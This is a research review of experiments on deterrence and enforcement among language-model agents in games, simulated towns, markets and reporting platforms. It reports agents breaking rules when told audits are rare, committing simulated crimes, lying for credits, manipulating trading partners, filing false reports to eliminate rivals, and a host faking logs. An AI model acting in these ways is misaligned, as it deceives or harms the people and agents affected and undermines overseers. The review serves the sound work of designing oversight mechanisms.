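Punishment is only one way to make defection unprofitable. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several others in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times.

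With repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, agents met new partners each round and saw those partners' records. With mediation, an agent could let a program decide for it, such as one that cooperates only if the other agent also lets it decide. With contracts, the agents agreed in advance on payments that depended on each agent's actions. The agents themselves proposed the programs and contracts and voted on them.

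The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. The last column comes from a calculation in which higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
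| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

A contract works like a fine that the offender pays to the victim. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. Each player therefore earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If they agree that a lone defector must pay its partner 2, each player instead earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

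The software detected every breach and always transferred the payment, so these results show what perfect enforcement can achieve. Tewolde and colleagues did not test contracts that sometimes fail. In the example, an agent that considered only its average payoff would defect again if the software enforced fewer than half of the payments.

Reputation did worse partly because the agents used it only to punish defection, not to reward cooperation. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Adding the records of a partner's own past partners, which in theory helps agents distinguish justified punishment from free-riding, reduced cooperation further.

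Selection matters in markets where firms choose their agents by results. Without repetition, mediation or contracts, the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, earned less and disappeared. Selection favored models that cooperated when one of these arrangements was in place. Lenient enforcement could therefore change which agents operate on a platform even if no individual agent changes its behavior, much as hockey teams replaced players whose main role was fighting.

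### Penalties described in words

Other researchers described a penalty in the prompt and recorded the model's choice. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, created 10,000 fictional people with ages, incomes and other traits drawn from national statistics. Each faced one temptation, such as stealing a luxury handbag from a shop. The researchers described six levels of consequences, from none at level 0 to more than seven years in prison at level 5.

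With Qwen2.5-72B, crime fell as the described consequences grew worse. At level 3, which for theft meant one to two years in prison, crime reached zero in all three scenarios, so heavier penalties could not reduce it further. The scenarios don't state the probability of being caught, and at level 0 the person is told to expect no legal consequences, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the punishment's severity from the effect of its certainty.

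The experiment also may not measure deterrence of the model itself, because the prompt asked the model to simulate the decision of the person described. The result therefore shows the model's predictions of what people would do. The model seems to have relied heavily on a few traits. In one country, 4.4% of the simulated drug users stole the bag and none of the others did. When Wang and colleagues left out the consequences, 12% of that country's simulated people committed an assault in a bar with Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.25% with Qwen.

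A second experiment in the same paper is more relevant to oversight. A DeepSeek model played a company and three workers, who spent four simulated months in conflict over pay and safety. The same model ran the courts and legislature. In one version, any ruling or law that favored the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed in the company's favor. In that version, the workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits instead of 7, while the company filed 4.3 instead of 0.8. As the exploitation grew worse, the workers turned to protest and sabotage.

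This is some evidence that biased enforcement can lead to escalation, because the injured side stops reporting violations and retaliates. However, there were only six runs of each version, and a language model also decided what happened after each action.

Telling agents about a weak penalty can make them less compliant than mentioning no penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and instructed them to watch costs. A regulation required the company to buy from environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered sooner.

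When the prompt only stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash, from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4 31B, and from 83% to 62% in GLM 4.7 Flash. Five models still complied every time, and the other four fell by 4 to 12 percentage points.

Becker's condition explains only part of this result. The fine equals the saving, so breaking the rule is profitable on average if there is any chance of escaping the fine. But breaking the rule is even more profitable when there is no fine, and nearly all the models complied then. They were apparently following an instruction, and the extra sentence led some of them to calculate whether breaking the rule was profitable. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with the parents in Haifa who came later once they were fined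 for lateness. The sentence also revealed that enforcement was weak, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fine or the low risk of being caught changed the models' choices. Either way, an operator has little reason to tell its agents that audits are rare.

### Why the results conflict

Comparing *Corrupted by Reasoning* with *CoopEval* shows that results depend heavily on the set-up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that conventional models cooperated and reasoning models often didn't. *CoopEval* found that newer models, including Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, almost always defected in one-shot games. GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, never free-rode in *Corrupted by Reasoning* but did so about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. A difference between models can't easily explain that gap. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, GPT-4o played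 15 rounds, could join a group with sanctions and had no stated goal. In *CoopEval*, it played once, without sanctions, and was told to maximise its own points.

Smaller changes in wording also affect models' behavior. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order in which the prompt listed two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, replacing the command with a neutral statement that the regulation existed left Qwen 3.5 Flash fully compliant but reduced GLM's compliance from 83% to 19%. After sanctions failed in their simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggested that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on the penalties it faces.

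Results also depend on who holds the power to punish. Anger leads many people to punish free-riders at their own expense, but language models show little sign of a similar inclination. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote rules for their own societies in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties, but always for an overseer or the simulation itself to impose, never for agents to impose on one another at their own expense. Giving a single agent the power to punish avoids the need for peer punishment, but results then depend on whether that agent takes bribes and how well it sets fines.

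Finally, a model may recognise a famous experiment and repeat its published result. Bin Tareaf found that eight of eleven models matched people's average contribution in the first round of the public goods game, but none matched it at the end of the game. To test for memorisation, he changed the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, but in his version the player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any lower offer earned more than accepting it. Of the twelve models, only the one trained to reason set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Two others moved theirs part of the way, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.

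A model that doesn't adjust to a new payoff in a familiar game may not adjust to a new penalty in that game, even if it would respond to the same penalty in a workplace task. Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing task doesn't resemble a classic experiment, so it is a better guide to how deployed agents might react to evidence that enforcement is weak.

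## Simulated towns of AI agents with and without enforcement

Economic games allow an agent only a few moves, such as contributing, withholding or punishing. In a simulated town, agents have jobs, neighbors and dozens of possible actions, and most of what they do is unrelated to crime. Researchers have used such towns to compare unenforced laws, sanctions for offenders, and software that blocks criminal actions.

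### A town without enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town of ten language-model agents that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days. Each agent has a profession, a long-term memory and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, publishing and voting. An agent constantly loses energy, must spend credits to recharge, and dies if it runs out. A five-article constitution sets out civic duties and economic rules, and residents can amend it with a 70% vote.

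Agents can also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings. The tool descriptions label these acts illegal or criminal, and the description for punching warns that assault "may result in consequences". In practice, offenders faced a penalty only if the residents voted for one. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who studied the town's logs, the complaints had no effect. The agents' instructions were also ambiguous, because they listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence and then stated that physical violence was criminal.

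Emergence AI ran five versions of the town that differed only in the models behind the agents. The crime totals come from its post about the project, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Grok town lasted only about four days, so its daily crime rate was about the same as the Gemini town's. The Grok town's agents seem to have died from lack of energy, not from violence. No version of the town enforced its laws, so the comparison shows how differently the models behave without enforcement, but not how they would respond to it.

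Akkil and colleagues ran each version of the town several times and found similar overall patterns, but they give figures for only one run of each. The crime counts for the mixed town are also inconsistent, with 352 in the post and a total of 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent.

The Claude agents had no recorded crimes, but some broke the town's rule against deception. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 messages in which Claude agents asked for credits by falsely claiming to have none. This was the most in any town, although one lie sent to five agents counted five times. The researchers used a language model to flag possible lies, then checked the flags against the town's records. In the mixed and Gemini towns, they could confirm only 17 of 44 flags. Some of the flagged messages were truthful complaints about theft and arson, so an overseer that relied on the model's flags would sometimes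 have punished agents for reporting crimes.

Claude agents committed three crimes in the mixed town and none in their own, and Akkil and colleagues argue from this that agents absorb the norms of those around them. But one agent, Kade, committed all three crimes, each against a Gemini agent called Flora. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice without being punished, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Kade harmed nobody else, so this looks like retaliation for unpunished crimes rather than absorbed norms. Grok agents committed crimes less often in the mixed town, where crimes made up 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes.

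Escalation was clearer in the all-Grok town. On the first day, one agent punched another, which immediately punched back. Within 90 minutes, a third agent had threatened and robbed one of the two, and the victim had threatened it back. Similar chains of retaliation continued until the town died out.

### Four ways to treat a crime

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when such a town enforces its laws. Emergence AI had not released the software, so they built a smaller version, CoordX World, from the published prompts, profiles and logs. Ten agents have 39 tools and take one turn per simulated hour for two or three days. All the agents run on a newer Grok model, because the researchers considered the original Grok town the worst case. In November 2026 the researchers reported four studies totaling 79 runs. They had registered each study's hypotheses before its main runs began.

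CoordX is a protocol for keeping shared records. Every action becomes an entry with the digital signature of the agent that took it, so the agent can't plausibly deny the action later. The protocol can also check an action against a set of rules before it takes effect. The researchers compared four main conditions:

| Condition | What happens to a crime |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | It takes effect, and the offender faces no penalty |
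| Sanctions with witness proof | A victim or witness can report it, and some reports lead to a sanction |
| Sanctions with certain proof | Every report of a real crime leads to a sanction, because the record proves it |
| Refusal | The software rejects the action, so it never takes effect |

With witness proof, the chance that a report succeeded came from crime statistics for New South Wales, Australia. The chance was 48.6% for intimidation, 30% for a punch, 21.1% for theft and 6.5% for arson. Each agent's prompt truthfully described the enforcement in its town.

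Study 1 consisted of 21 runs and focused on refusal, which let no crimes through. It also included towns where every action was signed but none was refused or punished. These averaged 8.7 crimes a run, compared with 12.3 in towns without signatures, but individual runs ranged from 0 to 33, so the difference is only weak evidence that signatures reduced crime. People in Fehr and Gächter's experiments likewise contributed no more when others could see who was free-riding but couldn't punish them.

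Many agents in Study 1 died because they stopped recharging while they still had credits, so the researchers made survival easier in later studies. They also made crime more rewarding, since it had brought offenders almost nothing. A punch or a threat now earned 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's pay for work, and a theft could yield up to 40 credits.

### Sanctions and the main offender

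Study 2 ran each of the four conditions five times for three simulated days. One agent, called Anchor, committed most of the crimes, so the table separates it from the other nine.

| Condition | All crimes | Anchor's crimes | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Witness proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
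| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with sanctions than without enforcement, but this is weak evidence that sanctions provoke crime. The totals depended mostly on how active Anchor was. When proof was certain, they ranged from 2 crimes in one run to 123 in another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had too few runs.

Crime by the other nine agents fell by about half with witness proof and by about three quarters with certain proof. These agents had little chance to learn from experience, because the ten runs with sanctions included only 28 proven reports. The description of enforcement in their prompts may have influenced them more, as the mere threat of punishment did in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. If so, announcing enforcement can deter language models even when the overseer seldom imposes a penalty.

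Anchor's official role was conflict mediator, but its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The profile doesn't fully explain Anchor's behavior, because an agent with the same profile, running on Gemini in Emergence AI's mixed town, committed only three crimes. CoordX World used a different model and gave larger rewards for crime, and either difference could have made the instruction more dangerous.

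Sanctions were rare in Study 2 partly because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. They reported 16% of crimes with witness proof and 4% with certain proof. In Study 3, the researchers let agents report from anywhere and ran five two-day simulations of each type of sanction. Agents reported about a third of crimes in both conditions.

| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Proven reports |
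|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witness proof | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 (42%) |
| Certain proof | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 (92%) |

The three unproven reports in the second row did not match any crime. In four of the five pairs of runs, there was less crime when proof was certain, and the other nine agents accounted for almost half of the difference. But some agents read in their prompts that a reported crime "may be proven" and others that it always would be, so the study can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of the announcement.

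Neither type of sanction stopped offenders for long. The median gap before the next crime was one hour, an agent's next turn. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the offender committed another crime before the run ended. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours, leaving little time to reoffend.

Study 3 did not include a town without enforcement, but crimes per simulated day allow a rough comparison with Study 2. The towns without enforcement in Study 2 had 12.7 crimes a day, compared with 15.4 in Study 3's towns with witness proof and 11.8 in those with certain proof. Even with easy reporting and certain proof, total crime under sanctions was close to the level without enforcement. For the nine agents other than Anchor, the rates were 2.6 a day without enforcement, 2.8 with witness proof and 1.1 with certain proof. Study 3 thus repeated the apparent benefit of certain proof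 seen in Study 2, but not that of witness proof.

### Why crime still paid

Certain proof didn't make punishment certain, because agents left two thirds of crimes unreported. The chance of a sanction is the report rate multiplied by the chance that a report succeeds. Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimated the expected penalty for intimidation, the most common crime, using a report rate of 0.33 and a penalty of 210 points:

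certain proof: 0.33 × 1 × 210 ≈ 69

witness proof: 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34

Intimidation earned 80 points, so by Becker's condition it was still profitable in both cases. With certain proof, it would have become unprofitable if agents had reported more than 38% of crimes or if the penalty had exceeded about 242 points. With witness proof, it would have taken a report rate above 78% or a penalty above about 499 points. In theory, certain proof and a slightly larger penalty would have been enough to deter crime.

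A larger penalty probably would not have stopped Anchor. Study 2 also included six runs in which influence had no effect on pay, so intimidation brought no material benefit. Crime was lower than in the matching runs in three cases and higher in the other three, so the agents were probably not weighing gains against penalties.

The sanctions also left Anchor in the town, where it could offend again after each one. Ye and Steinhardt's marketing platform removes offenders, which would have stopped Anchor without changing its goals. CoordX World did not test automatic expulsion, so its results show only that repeated fines failed against one determined agent, and stronger sanctions might have worked.

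### Crimes against agents that report

After reports against them were proven, offenders committed 61 crimes against the agents that had reported them in Study 2, and 32 in Study 3. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these crimes as retribution and argue that enforcement based on reports exposes the reporters to harm.

The counts don't establish that motive. In each study they amount to about 12% of all crimes in the towns with sanctions, and an offender choosing victims at random would direct 11% of its crimes at each of the other nine agents. The comparison is rough, because some crimes happened before there was anyone to retaliate against, and some runs may have had several reporters. A single run also accounted for 25 of the 61 crimes in Study 2. A better test would check whether offenders attacked an agent more often after it reported them than before.

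However, reporting did not protect the reporter. An agent that cared only about its own safety would have had little reason to report Anchor, because Anchor usually offended again within the hour.

### Refusing the action

In the first two studies, the town's software refused 124 attempted crimes across the eight runs with complete refusal, and Anchor made 109 of those attempts. The crime count in these runs was necessarily zero, because an attempt counted as a crime only if the software carried it out.

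Anchor kept trying after a refusal, so refusal did not change its aims any more than sanctions did. Study 1 also included towns where the software allowed a limited number of each crime. In one of these runs, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. An overseer that blocks one harmful action may therefore push agents towards another that it still permits.

Refusal also works only for actions that software can recognise. The agents in CoordX World could still mislead or insult one another in ordinary messages, and the researchers did not measure whether they did so more often when crimes were impossible. On a marketing platform, software could easily stop a banned agent from posting, but it would have difficulty recognising every false claim in a post. The researchers also did not measure whether refusal interfered with legitimate work, although it removed only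 4 of the 39 tools.

The researchers had an interest in the outcome, since two of the three designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed the system of rules that refuses actions. They registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published their data, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results but can't correct for the choice of set-up. One model and one conflict-seeking profile produced most of the crime, and such an agent makes sanctions look weak and refusal look necessary. A population of agents that each offended occasionally would be a fairer test of deterrence.

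### An overseer that cheats

In the first three studies, an honest program enforced the rules. Study 4 divided the ten agents among three organisations. One of them, which owned Anchor and three other agents, hosted the town and was responsible for blocking crimes, keeping the only log and judging reports. The host was honest in half of these runs. In the other half, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from the log, and filed a false report against another organisation's agent every four hours.

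In the alternative, which had no host, each organisation checked every action itself, and an action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it. A sanction required confirmation from every organisation except the accused's. The researchers ran this version 20 times in total, with and without an organisation that attempted the same cheats.

| Arrangement | Crimes | False reports that led to sanctions |
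|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | – |
| Cheating host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared checks, all honest | 0 | – |
| Shared checks, one cheat | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host also rejected all 42 complaints that agents filed about real crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that most of these results follow from the design, because the cheating was a fixed script and the other two organisations were always honest. They did not test two organisations cooperating to cheat. Shared checks also create a new risk, since a dishonest organisation could refuse its rivals' legitimate actions, but the script did not include this behaviour.

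Agents of the two honest organisations kept reporting even when nothing came of it, although the researchers had expected them to give up. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the number of crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The host's cheating did not lead them to fight back either. They attempted 5 crimes against the host's agents when the host cheated and 6 when it was honest. No agent proposed removing any of the host's agents from the town.

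Crime did not spread among the unpunished agents either. The cheating host let all four of its agents commit crimes freely, but Anchor committed all 71, including 39 against agents of its own organisation. This is only limited evidence against norm erosion among these agents, because the runs lasted just two days and every prompt stated that the town refused crimes, so an agent would have had to infer from Anchor's example that this was untrue.

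### Guaranteed trades in a marketplace

A separate experiment compared prevention and punishment among agents that were not instructed to cause conflict. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) created a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents told to maximise their own earnings. Each agent could produce only one of three goods, at a cost of 1 point a unit, and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two that it consumed. Agents therefore had to trade to earn points, but an agent that received an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

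The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight arrangements. Under all of them, agents could talk and remember how their partners had behaved. Ng and Shen added programmed cheats that never delivered: 4 after round 50, another 4 after round 100 and 8 more after round 150. The table shows the average points earned by the other agents.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All rounds |
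|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed trades | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choice of trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talking only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions by other agents | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Under the best arrangement, two agents could hand their trade to a neutral program that prevented either from cheating. Agents used this free option for 58% of trades. The two worst arrangements relied on agents to start the punishment. In one, an agent could give up 1 point to remove 3 from another. In the other, an agent could give up 1 point to file a complaint, which took 5 points from a guilty trader and gave the victim 3.

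The regulator was a program that watched for frequent cheating and other warning signs, then moved from a warning to fines of 2, 4 and 6 points and finally a three-round suspension. Agents earned about 7% more with it than by talking alone, and their earnings held steady as the cheats arrived. This automatic punishment did far better than punishment that depended on agents to pay for it, which complicates Ng and Shen's conclusion that prevention works better than punishment.

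Ng and Shen's explanation for the poor results of sanctions is also incomplete. They argue that agents left others to spend points on punishment, as in Axelrod's simulations. But if agents had merely ignored the option to punish, they should have earned about as much as agents that could only talk. Agents that could punish earned 43% less, and most of that gap existed before the first cheat arrived. They may have wasted points punishing one another, or the threat of punishment may have discouraged trade.

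Chance may also have influenced the ranking, because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once. They later replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents told to sabotage the market that had guaranteed trades. The first version of the instructions raised the other agents' earnings by 14%, while the most harmful version lowered them by 13%. Ng and Shen suggest that the first saboteurs accidentally helped by trading more, but ordinary variation between runs could be just as large. The 871-point lead of guaranteed trades over sanctions is harder to attribute to chance than the smaller differences in the middle of the table.

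The neutral program could guarantee that both sides delivered once they agreed to trade, but it did not check messages, which the most successful saboteurs used to talk other agents out of trading. They mentioned a real trade that anyone could look up, then added a claim about motives that nobody could verify, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded the market with offers they didn't intend to honor. In the first 50 rounds after these saboteurs arrived, the other agents traded with each other 28.5% less than they did when simple cheats arrived instead.

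## Competing agents that can report one another

The saboteurs in Ng and Shen's market had to talk other agents out of trading. On a platform that acts on reports, an agent can harm a rival more directly by accusing it of a violation. People already do this to business competitors. In a lawsuit, Google (2023) alleged that a group opened at least 65 accounts and filed thousands of fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses*, the notices led to the removal of over 100,000 businesses' websites.

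Ye and Steinhardt tested whether AI agents would misuse reports in the same way and how a platform could limit the damage. Their marketing simulation is one of three settings, each lasting up to 15 rounds.

In the second setting, chatbots compete for users. Each round, the program pairs the agents at random and gives both members of a pair the same request. Five simulated users vote for the better answer, and the winner earns 1 point. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, forbid harmful content and deception, among other things.

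In the third, 4 to 20 fishing agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent may catch up to 100 fish a round, and the remaining fish reproduce. If fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody earns anything more. The rules come from a United Nations code for responsible fishing and require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

In all three settings, agents can report one another and the platform can remove them. Agents don't learn who reported them, so they can't take revenge on their accusers. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the researchers believe offenders did take revenge.

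### Making and judging the bad agents

Half of the agents in each run were meant to follow the rules and half were not. Ye and Steinhardt created the bad agents in two ways. The first was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such training can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks. They made the matching good agents by fine-tuning the same model on good advice and secure code. The fine-tuned bad agents represent misbehavior that no operator intended, and their instructions still told them to follow the rules.

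The second way was to instruct the agents to behave badly. One prompt told them to win at all costs but did not mention reports. Another suggested indirectly that they could use the platform's enforcement to get rid of competitors, and a third told them outright to file reports for that purpose. Even the mildest prompt told agents to disregard all ethical considerations and said that their rivals "will be eliminated", so it did much more than encourage competition.

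GPT-5-mini checked whether each agent's latest round clearly broke a rule, based on the agent's last three rounds, including its written reasoning. A report counted as accurate if GPT-5-mini had flagged the reported agent, and as false otherwise.

A more capable judge, GPT-5.4, agreed with GPT-5-mini on 81 to 89% of the agents, depending on the setting. Most disagreements were over violators that GPT-5-mini had missed. The stronger judge found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot setting and 37% in the fishery. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate. This matters less for comparisons between good and bad agents, because the same judge assessed the reports of both.

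### False reports against rivals

In the first experiment, the platform removed every reported agent without checking. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules more often than the good ones in all three settings, for example by inventing product claims and user endorsements. In the marketing and chatbot settings, a much larger share of the bad agents' reports was false, although nobody had trained or told them to misuse reports. The platform removed good agents in those two settings nearly as fast as bad ones.

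Some agents stated their motive for reporting others. One marketing agent planned to report another because their products seemed to compete directly. Bad agents reasoned this way far more often than good ones. A few also used private messages to threaten rivals or to ask other agents to report a third. These agents accused rivals to gain customers, unlike people who punish cooperators out of revenge.

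Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. False reports also became more common when they doubled the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples. But the rate of false reports hardly changed with the number of competitors or the number of rival posts agents could see. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), which studied language models competing in debates, likewise found that increasing the group from 4 to 10 agents had no significant effect on competitive behavior. Agents may misuse reports whenever they can, or they may be unable to adapt their tactics to the amount of competition.

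The judge affected those debates more than group size did. A fair judge made competitive behavior less frequent. A biased judge softened the models' tone but did not make them less competitive overall, and several became more sycophantic.

### Why the fishery differed

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports, which Ye and Steinhardt attribute to self-interest. Removing an agent that catches 100 fish a round leaves 100 more for the others, while removing one that catches 20 leaves only 20 more, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the worst offenders. A marketing agent, by contrast, can gain votes from the removal of any rival, whether or not that rival is honest.

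The share of agents breaking the rules doesn't explain why reports were more accurate in the fishery than in the chatbot setting. Even random reports would usually be accurate if most agents broke the rules, but GPT-5-mini flagged about 55% of agents in both settings in the sample used to compare the two judges. Violations may also be easier to identify in the fishery because everyone can see how much each agent caught, but this can't fully explain the difference. Agents told to win at all costs saw the same catches, yet they filed far more false reports than the fine-tuned agents and got most of the population removed within three rounds.

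### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules for acting on reports. The simplest, used in the first experiment, removes any agent that another agent reports.

Under the second rule, a small language model first checks the target's recent actions, and the platform removes the target only if the checker finds a clear violation. Unlike the judge, the checker can't see the agent's reasoning. The platform has to run a check for every report, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

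The third rule removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This stops repeated false reports, but it also removes honest agents that make one mistake and agents whose accurate reports the checker wrongly rejects.

The fourth rule gives each agent a reputation as a reporter, based on v, the number of its reports that the checker has upheld, and f, the number it has rejected:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

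The constants α and β set a new agent's reputation. Ye and Steinhardt used 2 and 1, which gives a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the platform runs a check when the score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a lower reputation needs others to report the same target. After the check, the platform updates the reputations of all the agents that contributed to the score and resets it.

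An agent can exploit this rule by mixing accurate reports with false ones. The fifth rule therefore makes each rejected report count for more than the one before:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

With k = 3, the first rejected report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. After one upheld and two rejected reports, an agent's reputation is 3/6, or 0.50, under the fourth rule and 3/13, or 0.23, under the fifth. The table also shows how many reports at that reputation it takes to trigger a check.

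| Upheld | Rejected | Reputation, equal weights | Reports needed | Reputation, escalating weights | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.02 | 36 |

Two thirds of the reports are false in both rows. With equal weights, the agent's reputation levels off at about one third however long it keeps reporting this way, while with escalating weights its reputation keeps falling towards zero. An agent that files 300 reports can still end with its starting reputation if 100 of them are false under equal weights, but only if no more than 9 are false under escalating weights.

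### Results in twelve settings

Ye and Steinhardt ran each rule eight times in every combination of the three settings and four kinds of bad agent. They plotted the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds. The score is the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would produce, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If a rule removes both groups at a steady pace, the score is the ratio of the two shares, so removing 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents scores 3.

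| Setting | Bad agents | Any report | Check first | Remove false reporters | Reputation | Escalating reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing | Win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing | Hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing | Order to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
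| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots | Hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots | Order to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery | Win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
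| Fishery | Hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery | Order to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters did best in five of the six cases where the prompt hinted at or ordered the misuse of reports, because those agents filed many false reports and were easier to catch. But with fine-tuned chatbots, this rule scored 0.72, worse than chance and removing every reported agent. Ye and Steinhardt explain that when bad agents file fewer false reports, the rule catches fewer of them but still removes good agents because of their own mistakes and the checker's.

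Escalating reputation came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases and never scored below 1.77. That makes it the safest choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it will face. It also needed less checking than the second rule in eight cases, although the amount ranged from 37% less to 71% more.

Small differences in the table mean little, because escalating reputation with fine-tuned marketing agents scored 2.76 there, over eight runs, but 3.40 in a separate test with four runs. The separate test also compared values of k from 1 to 7. The main experiment used 3, which was best in six of nine cases, while 1 was never best.

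The score is also a poor guide to how many violators remain. A rule that removes 20% of violators and 2% of compliant agents would score about 10 but leave 80% of the violators in place. The score favors cautious rules, so a platform where violations are very harmful might prefer a lower-scoring rule that removes more violators.

### One mistake or a pattern

The rules differ in how leniently they treat false reports. The second rule allows any number, the third allows none, and the two reputation rules allow an occasional one but give less weight to agents that file many.

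Stigler's case for light first penalties also applies to false reports, because a long record is better evidence than a single act. Suppose 10% of an honest agent's reports are false, compared with 60% of a dishonest agent's. The dishonest agent is then six times as likely as the honest one to make a false report on a given occasion, but 216 times as likely to make three in a row. An overseer can therefore forgive a first false report at little risk, but continuing to forgive them mostly benefits dishonest agents.

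Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse*, requires online platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded notices and then stop processing their notices for a reasonable period. Like the reputation rules, this takes away false reporters' influence without removing them from the platform.

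However, escalating reputation may become too harsh over time because the penalty depends on the number of false reports, not just the proportion of reports that are false. An honest agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a reputation of 0.68 after 100 reports, but 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in a 15-round simulation, but a permanent platform would need to let old mistakes expire or penalize only mistakes beyond the number expected from an honest agent.

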